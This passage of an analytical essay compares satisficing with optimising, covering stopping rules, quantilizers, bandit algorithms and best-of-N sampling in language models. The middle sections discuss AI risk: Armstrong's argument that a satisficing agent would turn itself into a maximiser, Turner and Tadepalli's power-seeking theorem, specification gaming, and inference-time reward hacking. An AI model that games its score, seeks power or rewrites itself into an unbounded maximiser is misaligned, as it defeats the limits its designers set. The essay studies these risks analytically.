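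This is the clearest support for the sceptical view that a search procedure can move the optimisation elsewhere. Weitzman's boxes show that the hidden optimisation needn't aim at a threshold. In both cases the searcher takes the first option that passes, so we can't tell from the form of the rule whether the searcher will gamble.

### What the searcher would have to know

Someone can use a stopping rule without optimising. If offers are uniformly distributed from 0 to 100 and the search cost is 2, only one stopping level is best, but a searcher could use any level in this table.

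| Aspiration level | Average number of looks | Average accepted offer | Average net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 71 |
| 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 75 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 75 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |
| 99 | 100 | 99.5 | −100.5 |

A searcher has to know the distribution of offers to work out that its level should be 80. If it believed that offers ran from 0 to 100 when they really ran from 40 to 60, it would set its level at 80 and never stop searching. The opposite mistake does much less harm. If the searcher set its level at 51, which is right for the narrow range, and offers really ran from 0 to 100, it would still earn about 71.

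This was Simon's own reply to his appendix. He thought that a seller who doesn't know the distribution would settle for a "more bumbling kind of rationality" and adjust the price by trial and error.

The best policy may not be an aspiration level if the seller learns the distribution from the offers and optimises along the way, as a defender of the optimising view might propose. Suppose that every offer in a poor market is 50, while offers in a rich market are 60 or 100 with equal probability, and each look costs 2. A seller who doesn't know which market they are in should accept 50, which shows that the market is poor, but refuse 60, which shows that 100 is available, so no single aspiration level fits both decisions.

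Lehrer and Li (2026), in *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations*, explain why this happens. When the distribution is known and the searcher can go back to earlier offers, its best offer can only improve, so the expected gain from another look never rises. When the distribution is unknown, a new offer can also make the searcher more optimistic, which may outweigh the improvement in its best offer. Lehrer and Li prove that a simple cutoff can still be optimal if the searcher sees exact values only for offers that beat its best so far and the possible distributions meet certain conditions.

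Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2020), in *Robust Sequential Search*, don't assume that the searcher has reliable beliefs about the distribution. They look for a rule that does reasonably well under any distribution, compared with what a searcher with the right beliefs could expect. Their searcher can return to earlier options but loses value by waiting. The best rules guarantee at least a quarter of the optimum in general, and at least half if options can take only two values. These rules stop at random, with a probability that rises with the value of the best option so far, because a searcher who knows nothing about future options can't be sure whether stopping or continuing is right.

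Schlag and Zapechelnyuk still optimise, because they choose the rule with the highest guaranteed fraction. But the theorist does the optimising, and the resulting rule isn't a fixed aspiration level. A person who decides to accept the first offer above 80 because 80 sounds like a good price hasn't solved any of these problems, even if 80 happens to be right.

### Deciding how to decide

Deciding how much effort to spend on choosing an aspiration level takes effort too, which is a problem for the suggestion that the searcher optimises at this higher level. Conlisk, in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996), writes P for the original problem and F for the step of taking into account the effort of thinking about a problem. If P is to choose the best option, F(P) is to choose how much effort to put into finding it, F(F(P)) is to choose how much effort to put into that choice, and so on without end.

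Some economists stop at F(P) and assume that people solve it perfectly, thinking for as long as further thought is worth the effort. Conlisk asks why someone who can't solve P should be able to solve F(P), which is often harder. People might learn the right amount of effort through experience, but only if they face a long series of problems for which that amount stays the same, and then actually settle on it. Conlisk concludes that the regress seems to prevent optimisation from being the ultimate basis of behaviour, though he thinks it is sensible for economists to model P and F(P) and ignore the later problems.

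Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argues that the regress has an end. Suppose you can take $100 or a prize whose value depends on whether a given 500-digit number is prime. You could choose straight away, try to work out the answer, or buy a book of algorithms that might help. Lipman starts with the two basic actions and adds every way of deciding between them, then every way of choosing among those, and so on. At each stage he also adds the agent's uncertainty about the new options.

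Lipman proves that if there is a limit on how much a single computation can reveal, the construction eventually reaches a set of options that needs no additions. Getting there generally takes more than an ordinary infinite sequence of stages, because after such a sequence the agent may have new procedures that draw on all the stages at once. Once the set is complete, the agent chooses whichever option it thinks best.

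This removes the logical objection to describing a limited agent as an optimiser. But the theorist, not the agent, builds the sequence. The proof also doesn't show how to find the agent's perceptions, which may be badly wrong. A seller who picks 80 on a hunch and a seller who computes it can both be doing what they think best. In this sense almost any search satisficer is an optimiser, but its goal could still be either a high expected payoff or a high chance of reaching a threshold.

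The regress is just as much of a problem for satisficing, though some people think satisficing avoids it. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed that people should stop deliberating at some level and take a satisfactory action. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, replies that a search satisficer still needs an aspiration level, an order of search and a way of adjusting the level, and that people can and often do deliberate about all three. An action taken without deliberation also may not be satisfactory.

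Thorstad's own solution is to judge actions and procedures separately. He describes a traveller who wants a hotel room for less than $150 within five miles of a conference. She rejects an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and later books a barely satisfactory one near the top of her price range. Satisficing may have been the best way for her to decide, given the time and effort that thinking takes, even though she booked the wrong room. By the same reasoning, even if a stopping rule is the best procedure, it may not lead to the best choice, or a safe one, on a particular occasion.

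### Instrumental and genuine satisficing

Philosophers have a related dispute about whether someone can rationally stop at "good enough" even when the time saved has no other use. Someone who would do so is a genuine satisficer. An instrumental satisficer stops because the time saved is worth more elsewhere, and the optimising view fits that case well.

The philosopher Michael Slote defended genuine satisficing with the example of a woman who asks a satisfactory price for her home, although she could get more with no extra delay or uncertainty. Thorstad finds it hard to see how she can rationally turn down free money, since she could at least give it to charity. *We Are Optimizers*, an undated philosophical manuscript, gives a starker example in which a seller has five firm offers, each 20 per cent above the last, loses nothing by waiting, and has only price at stake. It argues that any good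 reason for taking the fourth offer, such as friendship with the buyer, would be a further value to count, and that the fourth offer may be the best once the seller counts it.

These examples differ from a search satisficer's usual position, since someone who stops at the first acceptable offer normally hasn't seen a better one. The stopping rule doesn't include a reason for stopping, so an instrumental and a genuine satisficer could follow it in the same way.

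The manuscript also applies its argument to a holiday example from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan, who was content to stay on the Italian Riviera although she would have been happier in Rome. Suppose she has seven days left, and a day is worth 10 on the Riviera and 12 in Rome. If the journey takes a day and the hassle subtracts 2, going to Rome is worth 6 × 12 − 2 = 70, the same as staying, so she is optimising if she stays. If the hassle subtracted only 1, going would be worth 71, and she would be satisficing if she stayed.

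The philosopher David Schmidtz objects that this kind of reinterpretation credits people with calculations they often don't perform and intentions they often don't have. *We Are Optimizers* replies that people often do perform such calculations, and that satisficing is just as much an interpretation of what they are thinking. The reply is fair, but it weakens the claim that all satisficing is really optimising. If any reason for stopping can count as a value to maximise, no choice could show that an agent wasn't an optimiser. For example, an agent that keeps a safe 95 and one that gives it up for GAMBLE would both count as optimisers.

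## How much depends on where the candidate options come from?

A search satisficer can only accept an option it comes across. If a dangerous option passes its test but almost never turns up, the search will usually end at something else. A threshold maximiser lacks this protection because it considers every option, however rare.

The strength of this protection depends on the candidate generator. It is easiest to calculate when the generator draws each option independently from the same distribution.

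### Independent draws

Let D(a) be the probability that a draw produces option a, and let q be the probability that a draw produces an option that passes. To accept a on draw k, the search must first reject k − 1 draws, which happens with probability (1 − q)^(k−1). If a passes the test, the search therefore ends at a with probability

D(a) × [1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + …] = D(a)/q.

The probability that the search accepts a given passing option is that option's original probability divided by q, the total probability of all passing options. The search takes 1/q draws on average.

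Now give every option a cost c(a) that is never negative and that the test may ignore. The expected cost of the accepted option is the sum of c(a)D(a)/q over the passing options. Including the failing options can only make this sum larger, so

expected cost of the accepted option ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of a single draw.

If one draw in 100 passes and one in a million produces a particular harmful plan, the search accepts that plan with probability at most 1 in 10,000.

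This matters for the success-probability test, which both option A from earlier (a 0.92 chance of 100, otherwise 95) and option B (a 0.93 chance of 100, otherwise −1,000,000) pass. If one draw in 100 is A, one in a million is B and the rest fail the test, a search satisficer that requires a 0.9 chance of success takes B in about one search in 10,000, whereas a threshold maximiser that compares everything the generator could produce takes B every time.

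The limit applies to a single search. An agent that ran 10,000 such searches would have about a 63 per cent chance of taking B at least once. The limit also doesn't count any harm done by examining options, and each search examines 100 on average.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer uses the same kind of restricted distribution but fixes q in advance. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. In MIRI's *New paper*, a quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from, for example, the top 10 per cent. The base distribution might reflect how likely a person is to take each action. The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer the limit is 100 times.

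A search satisficer whose aspiration level falls at the top 1 per cent behaves just like a 0.01-quantilizer. But a designer who sets the level doesn't choose q directly and may not know the value of q. Suppose the expected payoffs of ordinary plans follow a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 20. Suppose also that one plan in a million is harmful and scores high enough to pass at any level.

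| Aspiration level | Share of ordinary plans that pass | Average number of draws | Chance of accepting the harmful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.16 | 6 | 0.000006 |
| 90 | 0.023 | 44 | 0.00004 |
| 110 | 0.0013 | 740 | 0.0007 |
| 130 | 0.00003 | 31,000 | 0.03 |
| 150 | 0.0000003 | 780,000 | 0.78 |

Raising the level from 90 to 130 makes the harmful plan about 700 times as likely, though it may look like a modest request for better plans. A large number of draws gives some warning of this risk, and a better generator would reduce it. If the mean payoff of ordinary plans rose to 90, a level of 130 would pass 2.3 per cent of them, and the risk would fall back to 0.00004, provided that harmful plans had not also become more common.

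The limit also requires that losses are never negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true value of an action into the part that the agent's score counts and a hidden part that the score leaves out. If the hidden part is never positive and its average loss under the base distribution is at most k, a quantilizer's average loss from it is at most k/q. Taylor proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee in this case.

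The guarantee can fail when hidden gains offset hidden damage in the average. Suppose 1 per cent of plans do hidden damage of 1,000,000 and another 1 per cent do hidden good of 1,000,000, so the average hidden effect is zero. If the damaging plans make up the top 1 per cent by score, a 0.01-quantilizer always picks a damaging plan. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying the base distribution unchanged gives any guarantee.

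Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but the score rewarded it for leaning forward, and a program trained to maximise the score leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations, and they outperformed the maximisers on the true goal in all three tasks. In the hopping task, a 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat a program that copied all the demonstrations, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than that program in the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task to which Taylor's guarantee applied.

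Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular steps in a row, and a person takes each one with probability 0.1. The person causes the disaster once in 10 billion tries. If each of those steps is also the top 10 per cent of the available actions by score, an agent that chooses from the top 10 per cent at every step always causes it. An agent that quantilizes once over whole plans would cause it at most ten times as often as the person.

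### Is this just a little optimisation?

Choosing at random from the top half of a distribution takes one bit of selection, and choosing from the top fraction q takes log2(1/q) bits, or about 6.6 bits for q = 0.01. Critics object that a quantilizer, which chooses this way, is therefore just an optimiser with a limit on the length of its output.

The argument assumes that the base distribution consists of random computer programs, so a strategy that takes n bits to write turns up about once in 2^n draws. Everything in the top 2^−n of the distribution must then score at least as well as the best n-bit strategy. Conversely, an optimiser could use a fixed random-number formula to list sample strategies, find one in the top 2^−n, and output its position in the list. It should find one within roughly the first 2^n entries, so the position takes about n bits to write. The quantilizer and the optimiser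 therefore score equally well, apart from a fixed number of extra bits.

This is a serious problem for a quantilizer that uses random programs. Suppose a harmful plan takes 40 bits to write, and useful plans are so rare that q has to be 2^−60. The harmful plan's share is 2^−40, far greater than q, so the limit gives no protection.

But the number of bits measures only how far the agent moves from its generator, and some generators are much better starting points than others. Suppose only one program of 200 characters does a job. Finding it by typing at random on 64 keys takes 1,200 bits of selection. If one in 100 attempts by human programmers succeeds, selecting a success from their attempts takes 6.6 bits. The programmers may also write almost none of the harmful programs that random typing would produce. The objection is right about the amount of optimisation, but it doesn't show that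 6.6 bits are dangerous.

But a safe generator may not be useful. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that a single sample from an AI model imitating a good person is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. If one sample in a billion is a solution and one in a trillion is a disaster, searching for a solution leads to disaster at most once in 1,000 searches. If disasters were as common as solutions, this limit would offer no protection. The post suggests prompting the model to imitate an extremely capable person, which should make solutions more common. The prompt also changes the generator, so a designer would need a new estimate of how common disasters are.

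### When the generator optimises

A generator may optimise before any option reaches the acceptability test. Suppose a planning program always proposes the plan with the highest score, and that plan is harmful. Every draw passes the test, so q is 1 and the search adds no risk. The formula still holds, but the first draw is already the harmful plan.

The formula doesn't hold if the options are sorted. Suppose 10,000 plans out of a million pass, and one of those 10,000 is harmful. A search in random order has a 1 in 10,000 chance of accepting the harmful plan. But if the plans are sorted from easiest to hardest and the harmful one is the easiest that passes, the search always accepts it.

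A generator that learns from rejections can have a similar effect. Suppose harmful plans start as one draw in a million and their share doubles after every rejection, while acceptable harmless plans stay at 1 per cent of draws. The search then ends at a harmful plan about four times in five, even though it never ranks one plan above another.

### Handing the task to a maximiser

Armstrong's main argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* relies on an ordering by ease. He considers an agent that can improve itself and has a strategy for bringing its expected utility up to the required level. If U is the utility and E is the expected value, then in general

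E[U, if some agent maximises U] ≥ E[U, if some agent satisfices U].

So if the agent's own strategy would meet the standard, the agent would also meet it by turning itself into a maximiser and letting the maximiser carry out the strategy. Armstrong argues that this is the easier way when the strategy is complicated and self-modification is simple. He concludes that satisficers are likely to be as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers rule this out very carefully.

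The inequality shows only that delegation is acceptable. A search satisficer will delegate if it finds that option before any other acceptable plan. One of Armstrong's readers noted that his conclusion follows if easier options come first and self-modification is easy. Another reader worried that if a satisficer built a separate maximiser, the maximiser might carry on after the satisficer's threshold was met.

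With independent draws, a plan to delegate faces the same limit as any other plan. MIRI uses this to answer Armstrong's objection. Building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice, but a quantilizer is unlikely to do it if its base distribution gives delegation a low probability. That probability depends on the task. People routinely hand delivery routes and factory schedules to optimising software, so a generator that imitates them will propose some kinds of delegation quite often.

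A reader called BruceyB offered a case in which a satisficer has to change itself to meet its standard. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects

0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5.

As a maximiser, she would hold out for the 10 and expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9. Becoming a maximiser is the only option that meets her standard, so she changes herself into one.

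Another reader objected that the example mixes two definitions. If Sally maximises a payoff capped at 9, she has no reason to switch, because 9 and 10 are worth the same to her and she expects 8.5 either way. If she applies the mean test, she can see before the toss that an expected 9 is available. But she can't count on getting it unless she can commit to refusing the first prize.

Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she tested whole strategies instead of single moves. "Refuse 9 and take 10" has a mean of 9, which meets her standard. Armstrong concluded that a satisficer that chooses strategies would already behave like a maximiser. That is true here because only the best strategy meets her standard. If her standard were 8.5, accepting the 9 would meet it too, and she could take whichever strategy she thought of first.

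Even if Sally chooses one move at a time, she doesn't have to become a maximiser. She could raise her aspiration level to 10 for the day, or ask a friend to refuse the first prize for her. The example shows that a satisficer may need to change its future behaviour, but whether it chooses a small change or a dangerous one again depends on which option the generator produces first.

### Turner's result

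*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a more general reason to think satisficers are dangerous. Its satisficer picks uniformly at random among the options whose expected utility reaches a threshold. A search satisficer that goes through a finite list in random order does the same.

They illustrate the result with the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. With a threshold of 3, a satisficer is certain to survive in the two cases where death is worth 0, because only the cherry and the apple meet it. In the other four, death and one of the fruits meet it, so the satisficer survives half the time. Survival is therefore more likely than death under two of the assignments and equally likely under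 the rest.

The general result compares a smaller set of options, A, with a larger set, B, that contains n copies of A. Roughly, this means that n ways of swapping outcomes turn A into different parts of B and leave the full list of options unchanged. For any utility function, we can rearrange which outcomes get which utilities. At least n times as many of these rearrangements make the satisficer favour B over A as make it favour A over B. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision-maker retargetable if changing a parameter, such as its utility function, can redirect its choices in this way. They conclude that retargetable agents tend to seek power, because staying alive and gaining power tend to keep more outcomes within reach.

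The same result provably holds for agents that maximise or minimise expected utility, and for quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. In the Pac-Man example, a satisficer survives two thirds of the time on average over the six assignments, as often as a player who picks one of the three outcomes at random. The tendency comes from the number of options on each side.

It can therefore disappear when the generator proposes some options more often than others. Suppose 98 per cent of draws propose death, 1 per cent the cherry and 1 per cent the apple. The satisficer still survives when death is worth 0, but in the other four cases it dies about 99 per cent of the time, so most assignments now favour death. In the same way, if a generator rarely proposed seizing power, that rarity could outweigh the large number of ways to use power.

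The result also gives every rearrangement of the utilities equal weight, whereas designers choose goals for a purpose. Turner and Tadepalli say it does not prove that anyone will build power-seeking AI. Thorstad goes further in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, arguing that such theorems don't establish the claim about power-seeking that arguments for existential risk rely on. The theorem does show that when a search satisficer chooses uniformly at random among acceptable options, replacing "best" with "good enough" isn't a safeguard in itself.

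### Sampling from language models

Repeated sampling from a language model closely fits the independent-draws case, as long as the prompt stays the same and the model doesn't see its earlier attempts. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) treats responses as independent draws for best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates N responses and returns the highest-scoring one.

Best-of-N maximises only over its N random draws, so it returns response a with probability at most N × D(a). Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit on harm as a search in which 1 per cent of responses pass, and that search also takes 100 draws on average. The limit comes from random sampling, so an agent can benefit from it without satisficing.

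In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied systems that stop at the first response that passes a check. They had models write short programs, accepted those that passed a limited set of tests, and used a more thorough set to check whether the accepted programs were correct. Sampling more programs makes it more likely that one will pass, but a program that passes is no more likely to be correct.

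Suppose every correct program passes a set of tests, and so do 10 per cent of incorrect ones. A model that is right 20 per cent of the time produces 20 correct and 8 incorrect passing programs per 100 attempts, so 71 per cent of its accepted programs are right. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time does better with a single untested attempt. In experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, weaker models likewise produced more programs that passed limited tests but failed thorough ones. In many cases, a weaker model could not match a single attempt by a stronger model, even with unlimited sampling.

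They also gave each correct program a value of 1 and varied the penalty for accepting an incorrect one from 0 to 8. When mistakes carried a penalty, the best maximum number of attempts was often below 10 and sometimes zero, even with no penalty for computing. Tasks still unsolved after several attempts tend to be harder, and more of the programs that eventually pass are wrong. With a penalty of 4, accepting a program is worthwhile only if it is more than 80 per cent likely to be correct, so giving up can be better than continuing to search.

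A learned score can mislead a search in a similar way. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking as the point beyond which stronger selection keeps raising the score but lowers true quality. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that best-of-N is vulnerable to this when the scoring model is accurate only on typical responses. It therefore lowers the scores of unusual responses. A search satisficer with a very high aspiration level has the same weakness, because the only responses that pass may be unusual ones.

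Two other papers argue for a moderate threshold on safety scores. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) found that about 90 per cent of responses scoring above −12 on its scoring model were harmless. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) generated 20 responses to each prompt, scored them with a safety model and had GPT-4 judge which were safe. The share judged safe rose sharply near the threshold and levelled off at about 90 per cent. The paper therefore requires only that the score reach the threshold, since maximising it could make responses too cautious and weaken the model's reasoning.

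The levelling-off is good evidence that higher scores add little safety. About one in ten responses above the threshold was unsafe, and raising the threshold would not have removed them. The 90 per cent figure may not hold for another model, which might produce more unsafe responses, or ones more likely to pass the test. For safety-relevant decisions, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) recommends measuring an automatic checker's error rates again whenever the generator changes.

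## Which kind of satisficing do learning algorithms use?

Learning algorithms use both kinds. Some look for an action whose average reward reaches the aspiration level and then keep choosing it, so they are search satisficers. Others try to make individual rewards reach the level as often as possible, so they are threshold maximisers that must learn from experience how likely each action is to reach it.

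Researchers usually study these algorithms on the bandit problem, which takes its name from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). An agent repeatedly chooses from a set of actions, each of which gives random rewards from its own fixed distribution. The agent doesn't know the distributions and can learn about an action only by taking it, so it has to divide its trials between exploring unfamiliar actions and repeating the one that looks best. The usual measure of performance is regret, the expected reward the agent loses by not always taking the action with the highest mean reward. Without prior information about the rewards, even the best algorithms' regret keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of the number of trials, because they can never be certain which action is best.

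### Average rewards and single rewards

In *Satisficing in Gaussian bandit problems*, Reverdy and Leonard (2014) gave the agent a payoff of 1 on each trial where the reward reached the aspiration level and 0 otherwise. An action's mean payoff is then its chance of reaching that level, so an algorithm designed to maximise average reward can be used to maximise the success rate.

Their later paper with Vaibhav Srivastava, *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, also covers agents that judge an action by its mean reward. These agents either seek certainty that the mean is high enough, and so never stop exploring, or accept a confidence of 1 − δ. In a simulation with four actions, an agent that needed only 95 per cent confidence earned almost as much reward as one that sought certainty, and switched between actions about half as often.

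This confidence is about the action's average reward, not its next one. For example, after 200 trials of LONG SHOT, an agent would normally be more than 95 per cent sure that the action's mean reward is above 100. For single rewards, the paper adds a second threshold, a minimum chance of success, which gives the success-probability test.

The paper suggests using the mean when an agent makes many choices before the result matters, as an animal does when it gathers a day's food in small amounts. Repetition makes LONG SHOT much safer. One play leaves the agent with nothing 80 per cent of the time, but the average of 1,000 independent plays would almost certainly exceed 100. The mean test is therefore easier to defend in a bandit problem than in a single choice, as long as no single loss can ruin the agent.

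### Do thresholds on single rewards make an algorithm cautious?

Reverdy and Leonard describe their objective as risk-averse because it favours small, consistent rewards over larger, more variable ones. They tested it on two actions with normally distributed rewards and an aspiration level of 12. The first action had a mean of 12.2 and a standard deviation of 10, and the second a mean of 12.1 and a standard deviation of 1. The first has about a 0.51 chance of reaching 12 and the second about 0.54, so a satisficing agent should prefer the second. In 100 simulations, the satisficing agent's worst results were consistently better than those of an agent that maximised average reward.

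However, both means in this test are above the aspiration level, and the preference can reverse when the level is higher. Suppose a steady action has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1, while a volatile action has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4.

| Aspiration level | Steady action's chance of reaching it | Volatile action's chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
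| 9 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 12 | 0.001 | 0.16 |

At a level of 10, the threshold maximiser takes the volatile action. This action has a lower average reward than the steady one and gives a reward below 4 about 16 per cent of the time, which the steady action almost never does. An agent that maximised average reward would take the steady action at every level.

The reason is that, as in Stephens's model of the hungry bird, variability helps only when the mean is below the level. The preference between the steady and volatile actions switches at a level of about 9.33. In Reverdy and Leonard's example, the preference reverses if the level rises from 12 to 13, because the steadier action then has a 0.18 chance of reaching it and the other action has a 0.47 chance.

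*Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* claims, more carefully, that thresholds on observed rewards "can result in" more risk-averse algorithms. This is true when the threshold is low enough that the steadier actions usually reach it. Requiring a minimum probability of reaching the threshold doesn't remove the problem, since with a threshold of 10 and a required probability of 0.3, only the volatile action passes.

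### Policy satisficing and SAT-UCB

The simplest algorithms with a mean test follow a rule that Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018) call policy satisficing in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*. If at least one action's average reward so far is above the aspiration level, the agent takes the action with the highest average. Otherwise it picks an action at random. Unlike Simon's house seller, this agent may go back to searching, because a run of poor rewards can bring an accepted action's average below the aspiration level.

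The random choices become wasteful if no action can reach the level. Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, deal with this in an algorithm called SAT-UCB. It gives each action an upper confidence bound, which is its average so far plus a margin that is larger for actions with fewer trials. After trying every action once, it follows these rules:

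- If any action's average reaches the aspiration level, take one of those actions.
- If none does, but some upper confidence bounds reach the level, pick one of the actions with those bounds at random.
- If no upper confidence bound reaches the level, take the action with the highest bound, as a standard maximising algorithm would.

The third rule is a relaxation rule, and it makes the agent maximise average reward when the level seems out of reach.

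Michel and colleagues measure performance by satisficing regret. If m_t is the mean reward of the action taken on trial t and S is the aspiration level, satisficing regret is the sum over all trials of

max(S − m_t, 0).

An action whose mean is at or above S adds nothing, and a surplus on one trial can't make up for a shortfall on another. With S at 10, the steady action adds 1 per trial and the volatile action adds 2, so the steady action does better on this measure even though the volatile one is more likely to yield 10.

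Since max(S − m, 0) = S − min(m, S), minimising satisficing regret is the same as maximising the mean reward capped at S. The cap applies to the mean, so the measure ignores how much the rewards vary. The paperclip agent's payoff, min(E[X], 9), is capped in the same way. With S at 100, each trial of KEEP adds 5 to the regret, GAMBLE adds 70 and LONG SHOT adds nothing.

Michel and colleagues prove that if some action's mean is above S, SAT-UCB's expected satisficing regret stays below a fixed limit, however long the algorithm runs. This corrects a claim by Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard that the regret must grow logarithmically. Reverdy and colleagues relied on a result about finding every good action, but a satisficer needs to find only one.

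The limit depends on how close the failing actions are to S. Suppose the best action's mean is 0.1 above S, and rewards have a standard deviation of 1. A failing action 0.1 below S contributes at most about 90 to the total, while one 0.01 below contributes at most about 207. The closer action adds less to the total on each trial, but the agent may take much longer to recognise that it fails.

In experiments with 20 actions, four of which were good enough, SAT-UCB soon settled on a satisfactory action, while the standard algorithm kept trying unsatisfactory ones. SAT-UCB still has to try every action at least once. Michel and colleagues conclude that in the worst case satisficing limits total exploration but doesn't reduce the number of actions the agent has to explore.

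### SELECT

An agent can't try every action if there are infinitely many, as when it has to choose a price from a continuous range. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, developed an algorithm for such problems, called SELECT, and presented it at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. It works in rounds of three steps:

1. Run an ordinary maximising algorithm for a while, and pick an action at random from those it took.
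2. Take that action a set number of times.
3. Keep taking it for as long as its lower confidence bound, its average minus a margin for error, stays at or above S. When the bound falls below S, start a new, longer round.

After n trials of the candidate, the margin is √(4 log n / n). Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, S is 0.8, and the candidate has averaged 0.9. After 1,024 trials the bound is about 0.74, so SELECT rejects the candidate even though it is probably good enough. After 4,096 trials the bound is about 0.81, so SELECT keeps the candidate.

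SELECT is a search satisficer whose candidate generator is a maximiser. The generator concentrates on actions with high means, and the test accepts any candidate that seems good enough. When some action's mean is above S, SELECT's expected satisficing regret stays below a fixed limit. This limit depends on how far the best action's mean exceeds S, and actions with means just below S don't raise it. If no action's mean reaches S, SELECT's ordinary regret is about the same as that of the maximising algorithm it uses.

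Feng and colleagues found that SELECT can occasionally have runs with very high satisficing regret, even when its average regret is low. A modified version, SELECT-LITE, makes such runs much rarer. It reduces the risk of choosing actions with low means too many times, but it doesn't make the agent prefer steady rewards to volatile ones.

Later work applies the mean test to more complicated problems. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) adapts the three steps of SELECT to agents with limited resources. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner's *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs* considers problems in which actions also change the agent's situation. It again gives an algorithm with a fixed limit on satisficing regret when the level is achievable.

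### When no action can reach the level

Shinriki and colleagues study an algorithm called Risk-sensitive Satisficing, which has no separate rule for exploring. It gives action i the value

I_i = ρ_i × (r_i − S),

where r_i is the action's average reward so far and ρ_i is its share of all past trials. It then takes the action with the highest value.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi illustrate an earlier version, which uses the number of trials instead of the share and gives the same ranking. Suppose one action has averaged 0.4 over seven trials and another has averaged 0.6 over two. If S is 0.7, both fall short, and their values are 7 × (0.4 − 0.7) = −2.1 and 2 × (0.6 − 0.7) = −0.2, so the agent takes the action it has tried less. If S is 0.3, both are good enough, and their values are 0.7 and 0.6, so the agent stays with the action it has tried more, although its average is lower.

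Shinriki and colleagues show that the rule is equivalent to estimating each action's reward as

(1 − ρ_i) × S + ρ_i × r_i.

The agent in effect assumes that an action will just meet the aspiration level, S, until it has given the action a large share of its trials. Suppose S is 0.6 and the agent has tried an action 50 times, with an average of 0.2. After 100 trials across all actions, its estimate for that action is 0.4. If the agent then stops trying the action, the estimate rises to 0.58 by trial 1,000, even though the agent has kept all its data.

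In the main experiment, the agent had eight actions, each of which gave a reward of 1 or 0. Each action's chance of giving a 1 was drawn at random, and the results were averaged over 1,000 simulations. When S was halfway between the two highest chances, only the best action was good enough, and the algorithm had lower regret than SAT-UCB+, a simplified version of SAT-UCB. When S was fixed at 1.0, which no action could reach on average, regret grew linearly.

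An example with two actions shows why. Suppose they give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, and S is 1.0. Both values are negative, and each time the agent takes an action, that action's share rises and its value falls. The agent therefore switches between the actions, which keeps their values about equal, so ρ_1 × 0.1 = ρ_2 × 0.5. It takes the worse action on one trial in six indefinitely. After 6,000 trials, its expected reward is about 1,000 × 0.4 = 400 lower than if it had always taken the better action.

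Shinriki and colleagues also tested a version that lowers S as evidence builds up against the other actions. In the two-action example, if the better action has averaged 0.9 and the worse one 0.5, S falls to about 0.96 after four trials of the worse action and to about 0.90 after ten. When S started at 1.0, this version had lower regret than both the fixed-level version and SAT-UCB+. They have no proof that this way of adjusting S is the best.

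The experiment measured regret against the best action, because satisficing regret grows linearly for every algorithm when no action can reach the level. The results therefore show that lowering an unreachable level helps the agent to maximise. An agent with a low level could also have linear regret by this measure, because it kept choosing a second-best action that met its level.

### Unfamiliar actions and variable rewards

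Tamatsukuri and Takahashi call the algorithm "risk-seeking" when no action is good enough, by which they mean that it favours actions it has tried less often. The value rule uses an action's average reward and its share of trials, but not how much its rewards vary.

With S at 10, the steady action's mean reward falls short by 1 and the volatile action's by 2. Once the agent has good estimates of both means, Risk-sensitive Satisficing gives the steady action about two thirds of the trials and the volatile action one third. It would do the same if the volatile action always gave a reward of exactly 8. A threshold maximiser that has learned how often each action reaches 10 takes the volatile action almost every time, because that action's rewards vary enough to reach 10 more often.

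Shinriki and colleagues say that the algorithm's change of attitude is consistent with the behaviour of foraging animals. The resemblance is limited, because Caraco's hungry juncos preferred the variable dish after sampling both. The eight-action experiment can't show such a preference, because when rewards are only 1 or 0, an action's mean reward determines how much its rewards vary.

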